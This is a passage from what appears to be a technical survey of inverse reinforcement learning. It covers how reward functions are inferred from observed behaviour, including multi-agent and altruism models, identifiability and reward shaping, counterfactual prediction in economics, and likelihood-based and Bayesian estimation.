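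Si and colleagues also moved characters between stories, as a small test of transfer. In the Grimms' tale of the fisherman and his wife, an enchanted fish grants the wife's ever larger wishes. When they put the cooperative old man from the café in the fish's role, he granted every wish, as one would expect. But when they gave the wife the goals of her undemanding husband, she kept making demands. This was because the husband's main goal was to be loved, and in the simulated world having a request accepted made a character feel more loved. The wife also expected her husband to accept every request. To stop her, they changed the rules of the world so that her requests hurt her self-esteem. The fitted weights had reproduced the original story well, but that story had not revealed the fault in a transition rule.

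### Searching for the agent model instead

Pynadath and colleagues turned to the transition rules themselves in their 2016 work on semi-automated construction. They used a survey in which 433 people watched simulated news of an anthrax attack on Seattle and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they would leave the area. The respondents had also ranked four objectives, including their own survival and financial stability, so the researchers took the reward weights directly from these rankings. They took beliefs about the situation from other answers. The survey did not show what effects people expected their actions to have, such as whether antibiotics would protect them or whether they would lose their job if they moved away.

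Even after simplification, there were 273 possible links from actions to features of the situation, with nine settings each, and 52 from those features to the objectives, with 25 settings each. Pynadath and colleagues put the number of models at about 10²⁶⁰ by adding the counts for the two kinds of link, but the counts should be multiplied, which gives about 10³³³. To narrow the search, they asked the social scientists who had run the survey for an initial model and devised ten changes to it, each of which could be on or off, giving 1,024 models. For every respondent, each model computed the values of leaving and staying, converted them to a probability of leaving with a softmax choice rule, and converted that to a rating from 1 to 5. A model matched a respondent if its rating equaled the respondent's.

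The best model, which was the initial one, matched 127 people. Pynadath and colleagues' table of its predictions covers 406 people and shows 126 correct predictions. This is a weak result, because predicting a 3 for everybody would have been correct for 125.

Since a simulated population can contain agents of several kinds, they then added models one at a time, choosing each to match as many of the remaining people as possible. Five models covered 326 people and 17 covered 407, or 94%. A person counts as covered if any model in the set gives the right rating, which makes high coverage easy to reach. Five trivial rules, each always predicting a different rating, would cover everyone. They also ran a fairer test on 466 residents of the San Francisco area who had answered a similar survey. The initial model matched 30% of them, about the same as in Seattle, but coverage by the first five models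 fell from 75% to 66%.

The mismatches may have been more useful than the matches. Of the 26 people whom no model fitted, 19 leaned towards staying. Pynadath and colleagues took this as a sign that the models lacked a reason to stay, such as attachment to one's home. They also proposed using piecewise linear functions to trace a wrong prediction back to the links that contributed most to it, which would extend the 2004 idea from reward weights to the rest of the agent model.

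### When agents reason about each other

So far each agent's expectations about the others have been fixed. But the same action can imply quite different rewards depending on those expectations. Suppose that the invented bully thinks the teacher will punish him with probability p, and that without punishment his power would stay at 0.1 in the second step. The expected sum for attacking becomes (0.2 − 0.4p, 0.8), and attacking requires

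g₂ ≥ (0.125 + 0.5p) g₁.

If the bully is sure the teacher will do nothing, even a slight taste for laughter explains the attack, but if he is sure of punishment, the taste must be at least five times as strong. The observer therefore needs to know what the bully believes about the teacher's reward, since that belief determines what he expects the teacher to do.

Si and colleagues fit one character at a time while holding the others' goals fixed, which keeps the inequalities linear. Once a character's weights have changed, the other characters may have outdated beliefs about that character. The author can update those beliefs and fit again, or keep the misunderstanding because it makes better drama. An observer of real people can't choose what they believe, and must work out what they believed at the time.

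Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, first estimate what team members believe about each other's reward functions. In psychology, "theory of mind" means attributing beliefs and goals to others. The observer writes down a few candidate reward functions, or profiles, for each team member. After every action, the observer uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the profiles that made the action likely and lower that of the others. The probabilities at each moment are an estimate of what a watching teammate would have believed.

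The observer then recovers each agent's reward separately by maximum entropy estimation, which allows for noisy choices. The program takes a trial set of weights and simulates the agent alongside a teammate who behaves as the agent would have expected at that point. It compares the resulting feature counts with those in the record, adjusts the weights and repeats.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue mission built in PsychSim. A medic and an explorer search a grid for victims. Only the medic can treat victims or call for help, and the two must act together in the same place to evacuate anyone. The agents planned two steps ahead under known rewards and produced 16 records of 25 steps. Wu and colleagues gave the method these records and one of four assumptions about what each agent believed about its teammate. In the first, the agent knew the teammate's true reward,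 and in the second, it was convinced that the teammate wanted the exact opposite. In the other two, the method inferred the beliefs from three profiles, which included the true reward in only one of the two cases.

| Agent and feature | True weight | Teammate's reward known | Inferred, truth among profiles | Inferred, truth not among profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
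| Medic: treat | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: distance to a call for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The table omits two minor features of the medic's reward. It also has no column for the belief in opposite goals, because the weights never converged under that assumption.

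The medic's weights hardly depend on how the method obtained the beliefs. In every case, waiting is weighted about eight times too heavily and evacuating less than half as heavily as it should be. A medic who wants to evacuate someone has to wait for the explorer, so the recorded actions provide little evidence to distinguish the two motives. The explorer's weights vary much more. When the profiles include the true one, the order of the explorer's weights is reversed, with evacuation last instead of first. Wu and colleagues describe the weights inferred through theory of mind as very close to those found with the true teammate model, which is fair for the medic but not for the explorer.

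The recovered weights reproduced the original behaviour much better than they matched the true weights. The medic's feature counts in the record add up to about 34. Under the recovered weights, they were off by a total of 4.5 to 7.5, compared with 2.4 when Wu and colleagues reran the true weights with different random numbers. The explorer's counts were off by 1.3 to 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the true weights. In another test, the original agents did not know each other's rewards and had to learn about each other during the mission. The method again reproduced their behaviour well, with totals off by about 2.6 for each agent, but Wu and colleagues report no weights for this test. They have not yet tried the method on people, for whom someone would have to invent the profiles. They say the method's success seems to depend heavily on the choice of profiles.

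### Using equilibrium in place of beliefs

An observer can avoid modelling agents' beliefs by assuming that the agents have reached an equilibrium, in which none would gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept to theirs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, use a player's *regret*, the amount it could have gained by switching actions. They choose the most random prediction of joint play among those whose regret is no greater than that of the observed play, whatever the true reward weights may be. Regret is linear in the probabilities of joint actions, so this is a convex problem. The observer can predict behaviour without settling on one reward, but for the same reason the method is less useful for learning what each player wants.

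Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, do want to know that, and they split the answer in two. Agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ. In a group of n agents it acts to maximise

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards).

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative λ gains from their losses. PsychSim's sadistic bully would be close to the last kind.

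Watching one group may not be enough to separate the two parts. Suppose a cook gives up 0.2 of her own reward to pass an onion to a colleague, who earns 0.5 from it. She may be altruistic, with λ of at least 0.4, or she may enjoy passing onions. If she stops passing onions when paired with someone who has no use for them, altruism is the better explanation.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a theorem based on this intuition. They assume that each agent follows a softmax choice rule given the others' behaviour, and that the observer knows the resulting policies exactly. If the observer sees n + 1 agents, each in two different groups of n, the altruism levels are determined exactly and the intrinsic rewards are determined up to an added constant. The result requires that changing partners alter the transitions each agent faces by enough, which they state as a condition on the rank of a matrix.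 For three agents in two-player games, three pairings are enough.

For finite records, they propose two Bayesian methods. The first computes the equilibrium for each candidate reward and calculates how probable the record is under that equilibrium. The second estimates the agents' policies from the record, then gives more weight to rewards under which each policy is close to a softmax response to the others. The second method avoids solving for an equilibrium each time and was also more accurate in their experiments. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, using 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when the trajectories came from four different groups and 0.352 when they all came from one.

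Their other test was a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. All the chefs were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis recovered the chefs' intrinsic rewards and used them to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. With records from all three pairings, the partner behaved almost exactly like one built from the true rewards, even at levels of altruism far outside the chefs' range. With the rival method MAMQL, which used records from only one pairing, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner promoted rewards the chef did not have.

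Most of the advantage came from the extra pairings. With only one pairing, the altruism error of Villin and Dimitrakakis's method rose from 0.008 to 0.076, barely better than MAMQL's 0.080. The method also assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Those assumptions may suit long-standing colleagues, but they don't fit the strangers in the rescue mission, who learn what their teammates want as they go.

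## Why many reward functions produce the same actions

Even an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state cannot work out its reward from that alone. The wedge of prizes (a, b) that fitted the two-prize agent showed only part of the ambiguity, because the example assumed that going on gives no reward. Without that assumption there are four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state, and families of them lead to the same behaviour. This matters because rewards in the same family often lead to different predictions elsewhere.

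### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change a perfect maximiser's choices, so the reward functions that fit those choices form a cone. If an agent chooses noisily, its choices also reveal how large the rewards are relative to the noise. Under the softmax choice rule, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where the temperature σ sets how noisy its choices are. Doubling the rewards makes its choices more consistent unless σ doubles too. The observer can therefore recover rewards only as multiples of σ, and needs one reward of known size, such as the price of an engine, to convert the rest into dollars.

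Adding a constant c to every reward also doesn't change which policy is best if the process never ends. It raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9. In a problem with episodes, it can change behaviour. Subtracting 1 from the two-prize agent's reward for each action makes stopping at S worth −0.5 and going worth −1, so the agent now stops. The subtraction would make no difference only if it continued after the episode ended.

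Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes in 1999, which researchers call potential shaping. Take any function h of the state and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Along a trajectory, the agent gains γh(s₁) at the first step and, after discounting, loses γh(s₁) at the second, so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only −h(s₀). (In a problem with episodes, h must be zero at the end of each episode.) Every action value in state s therefore falls by h(s), whatever the agent does afterwards, so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

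Here is the two-prize example with h(M) = 1 and h zero elsewhere.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Action value under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S: go | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| M: stop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M: go | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The agent still walks from S to M and stops there. Under the true reward, it walks to M to get the prize. Under the shaped reward, it is rewarded for the walk itself and stops at M only to avoid a penalty.

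Now suppose the walk to M succeeds only half the time, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. Under the true reward, going is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, so the agent stops at S and takes 0.5. The shaped reward still gives 0.9 for setting out, so it predicts that the agent will go.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds for every set of transitions. In their version, the agent receives γh(s′) − h(s) when it arrives in s′. On the half-blocked road, it would then collect the 0.9 only when it reached M, and the prediction would be correct. But an observer who infers one number for each state and action has averaged over the old transitions, and that number does not change when the road does.

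### What choice probabilities leave open

Softmax choices carry more information than a perfect maximiser's, because the observer learns by how much the agent prefers one action to another. It is possible to say exactly what they leave open. For a softmax agent, the soft Bellman equation

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

takes the place of the maximum over actions. The choice rule then becomes σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

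r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If the observer knows the policy, the transitions, γ and σ, then only V is unknown on the right-hand side. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy does not constrain V. Any function v of the state can replace V, and the resulting reward satisfies r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation then becomes v(s) + σ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. Since the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, v is the value function for this reward, and the agent's policy is the observed π. Each v gives exactly one such reward, and no other rewards fit the policy.

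The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s). This reward fits any softmax policy perfectly, and an observer can write it down without knowing the transitions or the discount factor. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator and point out that it is the true reward shaped by its own value function. Under this reward, the expected future value is zero in every state, so an agent with no foresight would behave the same way. Observations from a single environment therefore cannot distinguish an agent that plans ahead from one that considers only immediate rewards, if those rewards happen to favor the same actions.

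At a temperature of 0.5, the two-prize agent goes at S 71.4% of the time and stops at M 88.1% of the time. On the half-blocked road it goes only 48.9% of the time, but the trivial reward still predicts 71.4%.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. This leaves |S| free numbers, one for each state. The two-prize example has four unknown rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers, h(S) and h(M). More data on the same behaviour would not reduce this shortfall, and the shortfall grows if the observer also has to infer what the agent believes about the transitions.

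### Assumptions that fix the reward

Since |S| numbers are missing, the observer could supply one for each state. Economists usually do this by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, a method that goes back to Hotz and Miller (1993) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Call that action J. Its row of the formula above reads

V(s) = r(s, J) − σ log π(J | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, J) V(s′),

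which is one linear equation per state with only V unknown. Solving these equations gives V, and the formula then gives every other reward.

The two-prize example already has such an anchor, since going on has zero reward in both states. At M, the agent goes on 11.9% of the time, so V(M) = −0.5 × log 0.119 ≈ 1.06, and the reward for stopping there is 1.06 + 0.5 × log 0.881 ≈ 1. The same steps at S give 0.5. If going on at M actually had a reward of 0.2, the observer would underestimate the big prize by 0.2 and the small one by 0.18. The estimated rewards would still fit the observed actions perfectly, but the observer would overestimate how often the agent goes on when the road is half-blocked.

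Such mistakes can easily happen in practice. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, consider a firm that pays a cost to enter a market, earns profits minus a fixed cost while it stays, and sells its equipment for scrap when it leaves. Data on scrap values are very rare, so researchers often set them to zero. This makes being in the market look less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry cost has to fall, sometimes below zero, to explain why firms enter. The model then fits the data exactly, but it can predict the wrong direction for the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs. If researchers set the fixed cost to zero instead, their estimates of profits, entry costs and scrap values are too high, and the model predicts too much entry and exit under the subsidy.

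Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Any two actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so a difference in their probabilities can only reflect where they lead:

σ log π(a | s) − σ log π(a′ | s) = γ × (expected V after a − expected V after a′).

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some V satisfies all these equations. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so the observer can test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, as well as use it to recover the reward. If a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to an added constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action.

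When transitions are deterministic, this condition means that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For example, suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step. From a white square it can reach only black ones, and vice versa, so no white square is linked to a black one. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every white square would not change any of the agent's choices. If the agent may also stand still, all the squares become linked and the reward is unique up to a constant.

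Fu and colleagues (2018) relied on a condition of this kind for an adversarial method that tries to remove shaping from the learned reward. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had stated the condition imprecisely with respect to the role of actions. Rawat and Rust note that rewards in economic applications nearly always depend on the action, so the assumption that they don't is often doubtful for people and firms.

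An observer can also recover the missing numbers when the agent has a deadline, provided that the reward is the same at every step and the observer knows any final reward. In the last step, a softmax agent's choices depend only on immediate and final rewards, so the observer can infer how much better one action is than another in the same state. One step earlier, the choices also depend on how good the next state is, so the observer can compare states. Kim and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this type for deterministic problems, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions. In a deterministic problem where the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, any horizon of at least d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant. The observer needs the policy for every number of steps remaining, which takes many runs. This method also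 fails on the chessboard where the agent cannot stand still, because the number of steps left and the colour of the current square fix how many black and white squares the agent will visit.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

Shaping terms depend on the transitions and the discount factor, so a reward that is wrong in this way usually stops fitting when either changes. Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two softmax agents with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors (or one agent observed twice). Write P and γ for the first environment and P̃ and γ̃ for the second. The condition is that if two functions w and w̃ satisfy

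w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every state and action,

then at least one of them must be constant. In other words, no shaping that matters in one environment can pass for shaping in the other. When this holds, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

For a perfect maximiser, a second environment only narrows the range of possible rewards. The two-prize agent goes when the road is open, so a ≤ 0.9b, and stops when the road is half blocked, so a ≥ 0.45b. Its record at M shows that b is positive, so a/b lies between 0.45 and 0.9. This excludes (−1, 1) and (0, 1), the nonzero rewards that the margin rule chose. An observer who could set the odds would next try a 75% chance of reaching M. The agent would go, which would lower the upper limit to 0.675, and each further trial would halve the range again. Amin and Singh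 (2016) studied such experiments, and Cao and colleagues report that suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

Suppose instead that the agent is the softmax one and that the observer does not know the reward for going on. The observer can calculate V(M) from the drop from 71.4% to 48.9%. The log-odds of going fall from 0.914 to −0.043, and multiplying the difference by σ gives 0.479. This must equal 0.45 × V(M), because halving the chance of arrival removes half of the 0.9 × V(M) that going was worth. V(M) is therefore 1.06, and the rewards at M are 1 for stopping and 0 for going on, which are the correct values.

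At S, the observer learns only that the reward for stopping is 0.5 higher than the reward for going. Adding the same amount to both rewards at S would not change the agent's behaviour in either environment, because no road leads back to S. The theorem's condition therefore fails here, though the observer can still predict the agent's behaviour for any probability of reaching M. Rolland and colleagues (2022) have a more general result on transfer with an incompletely identified reward. As Rawat and Rust summarise it, transfer is guaranteed to succeed if the observed environments have linearly independent transition matrices.

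Such theorems assume that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. With finite data, the environments have to differ by a lot for the estimates to be precise. If the observer sees a thousand departures from S in each environment, the estimate of V(M) has a standard error of about 0.1. If the second road had been open 99% of the time instead of 50%, the rate of going would have fallen only from 71.4% to 71.0%, well within sampling error. The equations would still have a unique solution, but the standard error of V(M) would be about 5.5, while its true value is 1.06. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of the condition number of their equations, which measures how much the equations amplify errors in the estimated policies and transitions.

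### Reporting the whole set or its centre

If the observer has only one environment and no trustworthy assumption to add, the most accurate answer is the whole feasible reward set. But that set may contain useless rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one, which removes the ambiguity of scale but still allows a reward function that assigns the same value to everything.

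That paper also gives a condition that guarantees another demonstrator will shrink the set. Let n be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, α the share of discounted time that the new one spends outside them, and ε the most by which the new one could fall short of the best possible average reward. The set shrinks if ε < α/n, because the new record then rules out a reward that the earlier ones allowed. That reward is 1/n for each visited pair and 0 elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under it, but the new one falls short by α/n, which is more than ε.

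Choosing actions in a new environment from the set of possible rewards requires a rule. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing rules by whether they pick any reward from the set, guard against the worst one or average over all of them. Suppose the observer has the wedge from the open road, knows that a and b lie between −1 and 1, and must choose for the agent on the half-blocked road. Picking any reward from the wedge could lead to either action. Going loses at most 0.45, if the reward is (0.9, 1), while stopping could lose 1.45, if it is (−1, 1), so guarding against the worst case favours going. Averaging also favours going, since the wedge's average reward is about (−0.25, 0.55). The agent itself would stop. Both rules give the wrong action because in most of the wedge the small prize is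 worth too little to stop for.

Lazzati and Metelli object to this kind of average because weighting all rewards within fixed limits equally does not weight all policies equally. In the two-prize example, if a and b are equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, "go at S, stop at M" is the best policy 36% of the time, and stopping in both states is best only 14% of the time. They instead limit the values and how far each action falls short of the best, and prove that this gives every deterministic policy equal weight.

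With these limits, the average has a simple formula. For a perfect maximiser, it assigns a reward of 1 to the observed action and 0 to any other in every state the agent visited. For a softmax agent that can reach every state, it is log π(a | s), up to scale and an added constant, so the centre of the feasible set is the trivial reward. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this average favours replaying the demonstrated actions. In one simulation, an agent on a grid moved right for a few steps and then stopped. When they reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved it left, the policy planned from the centre largely repeated the old actions. Repeating them may be the best one can do without further information, and in the original environment it is also optimal under the true reward. But an agent trying to reach a particular square would have chosen the opposite action after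 the controls were reversed.

### Predictions that every reward in the set agrees on

The observer often needs only the answer to a particular question about behaviour, not the reward itself, and some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the observed actions. The table compares the true two-prize reward with the shaped one under four changes.

| Change | True reward predicts | Shaped reward predicts |
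|---|---|---|
| A bonus of 0.5 for stopping at S | stop at S (1.0 against 0.9) | stop at S (1.0 against 0.9) |
| The agent may no longer stop at M | stop at S (0.5 against 0) | stop at S (0.5 against 0) |
| The reward for stopping at M falls by half | stop at S (0.5 against 0.45) | go (0.9 against 0.5) |
| The walk to M succeeds half the time | stop at S (0.5 against 0.45) | go (0.9 against 0.5) |

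A fixed bonus is safe because adding it before or after shaping gives the same reward. Removing an action is also safe because the remaining rewards are still shaped versions of the true ones. Halving a shaped reward may not be safe, because it also halves whatever the shaping added or subtracted. For example, the shaped reward for stopping at M is zero, so halving it leaves it unchanged.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for all reward functions that fit the observed actions to predict the same behaviour after a change. The conditions cover nearly any change an economist might simulate, and the observer can check them using only data on transitions. The predictions always agree when the change adds amounts fixed in advance to the rewards. They also agree when it removes an action, though further conditions apply if some states disappear too. They generally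 differ when the change introduces a percentage subsidy, alters the transitions, or gives one group of agents the rewards of another. Predicting whether people will be better off is harder still, because reward functions that imply the same behaviour may imply different gains in welfare.

These results apply to softmax agents and others whose noise has a known distribution, for which shaping is the only ambiguity left. An observer who has only the inequalities from a perfect maximiser can still mispredict what the agent will do when rewards change. For example, both (0.5, 1) and (0, 1) explain the original record, but if stopping at S earns a bonus of 0.5, the agent would stop under the first and go under the second.

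In one real example, Scott (2013) modelled whether American landowners plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero so that the data would determine the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced that assumption with data on land prices. If the price of a field measures what it is worth to its owner, it supplies the value function, which choices alone do not reveal. Under assumptions like this about the land market, they rejected Scott's zero costs. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

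When the answer does depend on which reward is true, the observer can still report a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest and largest values of a single outcome, such as average welfare, across the set of rewards that fit the observed actions. Under mild conditions, every value in between is also possible. The paper narrows the set only with assumptions that few would dispute, such as that entry costs are positive and profits rise with demand.

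They applied this to a study by Das, Roberts and Tybout (2007), which had compared subsidies for exporters and found that subsidies on export revenue returned the most for their cost and subsidies on entry costs the least. The original study had set fixed costs and scrap values to zero. The ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, as long as a firm's scrap value does not vary with its circumstances. If it can vary, entry subsidies rank first under some rewards that fit the data. In an earlier study of shipping, Kalouptsidi (2014) used demolition prices and found that scrap values vary dramatically.

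## Likelihood methods for agents that choose noisily

If an observer assumes that every recorded action was optimal, one mistake by the agent can rule out its true reward. Qiao and Beling express this assumption as a probability. Given a reward, an observed action has probability 1 if no alternative has a higher Q-value, and 0 otherwise. The probability of the whole record is the product of these values, so a single action that is suboptimal under the reward makes it 0, however well the reward explains the other actions.

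Noisy-choice methods replace the ones and zeros with a rule that gives every action a nonzero probability. The likelihood L(θ) is still the product of π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) over the record, but a mistake now lowers it without making it zero, and ten mistakes lower it more than one does. The observer can therefore learn from how often the agent took each action.

### The softmax choice rule

Nearly all of these methods use the softmax rule from the last section, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ). The probabilities depend only on differences in Q relative to σ. When there are two actions, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time if its Q is higher by σ, and 95% of the time if its Q is higher by 3σ. Worse mistakes are therefore rarer under this rule, so it poorly describes an agent that makes the same serious mistake every time.

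The Q in the formula can be computed under different assumptions about the agent's later choices. Take the two-prize agent with its true rewards, (0.5, 1), and σ = 1. With ordinary action values, stopping at M is worth 1 and going is worth 0, so the agent stops there with probability 0.731. At S, going is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 0.5, so the agent goes with probability 0.599. The sequence "go, stop" therefore has probability 0.731 × 0.599 = 0.438.

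This agent is a little inconsistent because it values M at 1, as if it were certain to take the prize there, but takes the prize only 73% of the time. An agent that accounted for its own mistakes would value M at 0.731 and go there with probability 0.539.

The soft Bellman equation is another way to make current and later choices consistent. It sets V(M) = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, so going is worth 1.182 at S. The agent then goes with probability 0.664, and "go, stop" has probability 0.731 × 0.664 = 0.486. M is worth more than the only prize there, for a reason that depends on how the noise is explained.

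### Two explanations of the noise

In Rust's explanation, the agent makes no mistakes. Each action a carries an extra reward ε(a) that the agent sees before choosing but the observer never sees. For Harold Zurcher, this reward might reflect a mechanic's report on a particular engine. The agent takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so its choice looks random only to someone who can't see ε(a).

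If these shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution with mean zero and scale σ, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that action a is best after the shocks are added. The expected value of the best action is then σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Replacing the maximum in the ordinary Bellman recursion with this expression gives the soft Bellman equation.

M is worth 1.313 because the agent will see two shocks there and choose accordingly. On average it gets 0.731 from the prize and 0.582 from favourable shocks.

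Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions about the shocks as restrictive and made largely to simplify computation. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no such formulas. The shocks must also be independent from one period to the next, given the observed state. For the buses, this would mean that an engine running badly this month is no more likely to run badly next month than any other engine with the same mileage.

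Machine-learning researchers more often say that the agent values randomness, so that it earns its ordinary reward plus σ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Maximising this total gives the same softmax probabilities and the same soft Bellman equation, and the bonus at M is again 0.582.

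Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why an agent should care how random its own policy is. They point to Matějka and McKay (2015), who derive softmax choices for an agent that loses utility by gathering information about its options, with the loss measured using entropy. That result covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require adding the agent's changing beliefs to the state.

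We cannot tell from the observed actions whether the agent responds to unseen shocks or has a taste for randomness, because both give the same probabilities. The distinction matters for measuring the agent's welfare. M is worth 1.313 to the agent if the shocks are real, but 0.731 if σ log Σ exp(Q/σ) is only a convenient way to model errors.

### Why one sequence is not enough

Suppose the observer has seen "go, stop" once and looks for the reward that makes it most probable, using soft values and σ = 1.

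| Reward (a, b) | Probability of going at S | Probability of stopping at M | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), the truth | 0.664 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| (0, 2) | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.768 |
| (−1, 5) | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| (−5, 10) | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.99995 |

The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as b grows and a falls, so no reward maximises it. If the record happens to contain none of a noisy agent's mistakes, it looks like the record of an agent with very strong preferences.

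Limiting the rewards gives an answer, but the limit largely determines that answer. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) requires weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. Here that requirement gives (0, 1), the same weights the margin rule gave with a moderate penalty.

More data can help more, as the ten runs from earlier show. Eight were "go, stop", one was "stop" and one was "go, go". At M the agent stopped eight times out of nine, so the best-fitting b is log 8 ≈ 2.08. It went at S nine times out of ten, which gives a ≈ −0.22. The estimate is finite because the agent took both actions in both states, but it is imprecise. The standard error of b is about 1.06, so the true value of 1 is about one standard error from the estimate.

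The estimate also depends on how often each action sequence occurs, unlike the estimate found by minimising the average shortfall. With five runs of "stop", four of "go, stop" and one of "go, go", the most likely reward becomes about (1.45, 1.39).

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A prior distribution over rewards also prevents the estimates from running off to infinity. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each recorded action as evidence and apply Bayes' rule:

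probability of θ given the record ∝ L(θ) × prior probability of θ.

The likelihood uses the softmax rule with ordinary action values, and the parameter α = 1/σ measures confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Suppose the observer knows that b = 1 and thinks that a is equally likely to be −1, 0, 0.5 or 1. With σ = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Value of a | Before any data | After one "go, stop" | After 100 visits to S, of which 60 were "go" |
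|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 33% | almost 0 |
| 0 | 25% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 23% | 91% |
| 1 | 25% | 18% | 4% |

One run barely shifts the prior, and in the direction of the wrong values. A hundred visits are enough to infer the values fairly well, because an agent that hated the small prize would not have taken it 40 times.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior to fit the problem. A uniform prior suits an observer with no opinion, while a Laplace prior, with its sharp peak at zero, suits problems in which most states carry almost no reward. For an adventure game, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy finds the single most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The L1 penalty in that method,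 which set the small prize to zero or below, therefore corresponds to a prior belief that rewards are sparse.

Anyone who needs a single estimate can use the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. An apprentice has a stronger reason to use it. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the mean reward. After one run in the table above, the mean of a is about −0.04, so an apprentice on the half-blocked road would set off for M. After 100 visits the mean is 0.49, just above 0.45, the value of going, so the apprentice would stop at S, as the agent itself would.

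The mean can still explain the record poorly. When the record ended after "go", (0.9, 1) and (0, −1) each explained it, but their average, (0.45, 0), did not.

With more than a few unknown rewards, the observer cannot list every candidate and has to sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors and keeps track of the current optimal policy:

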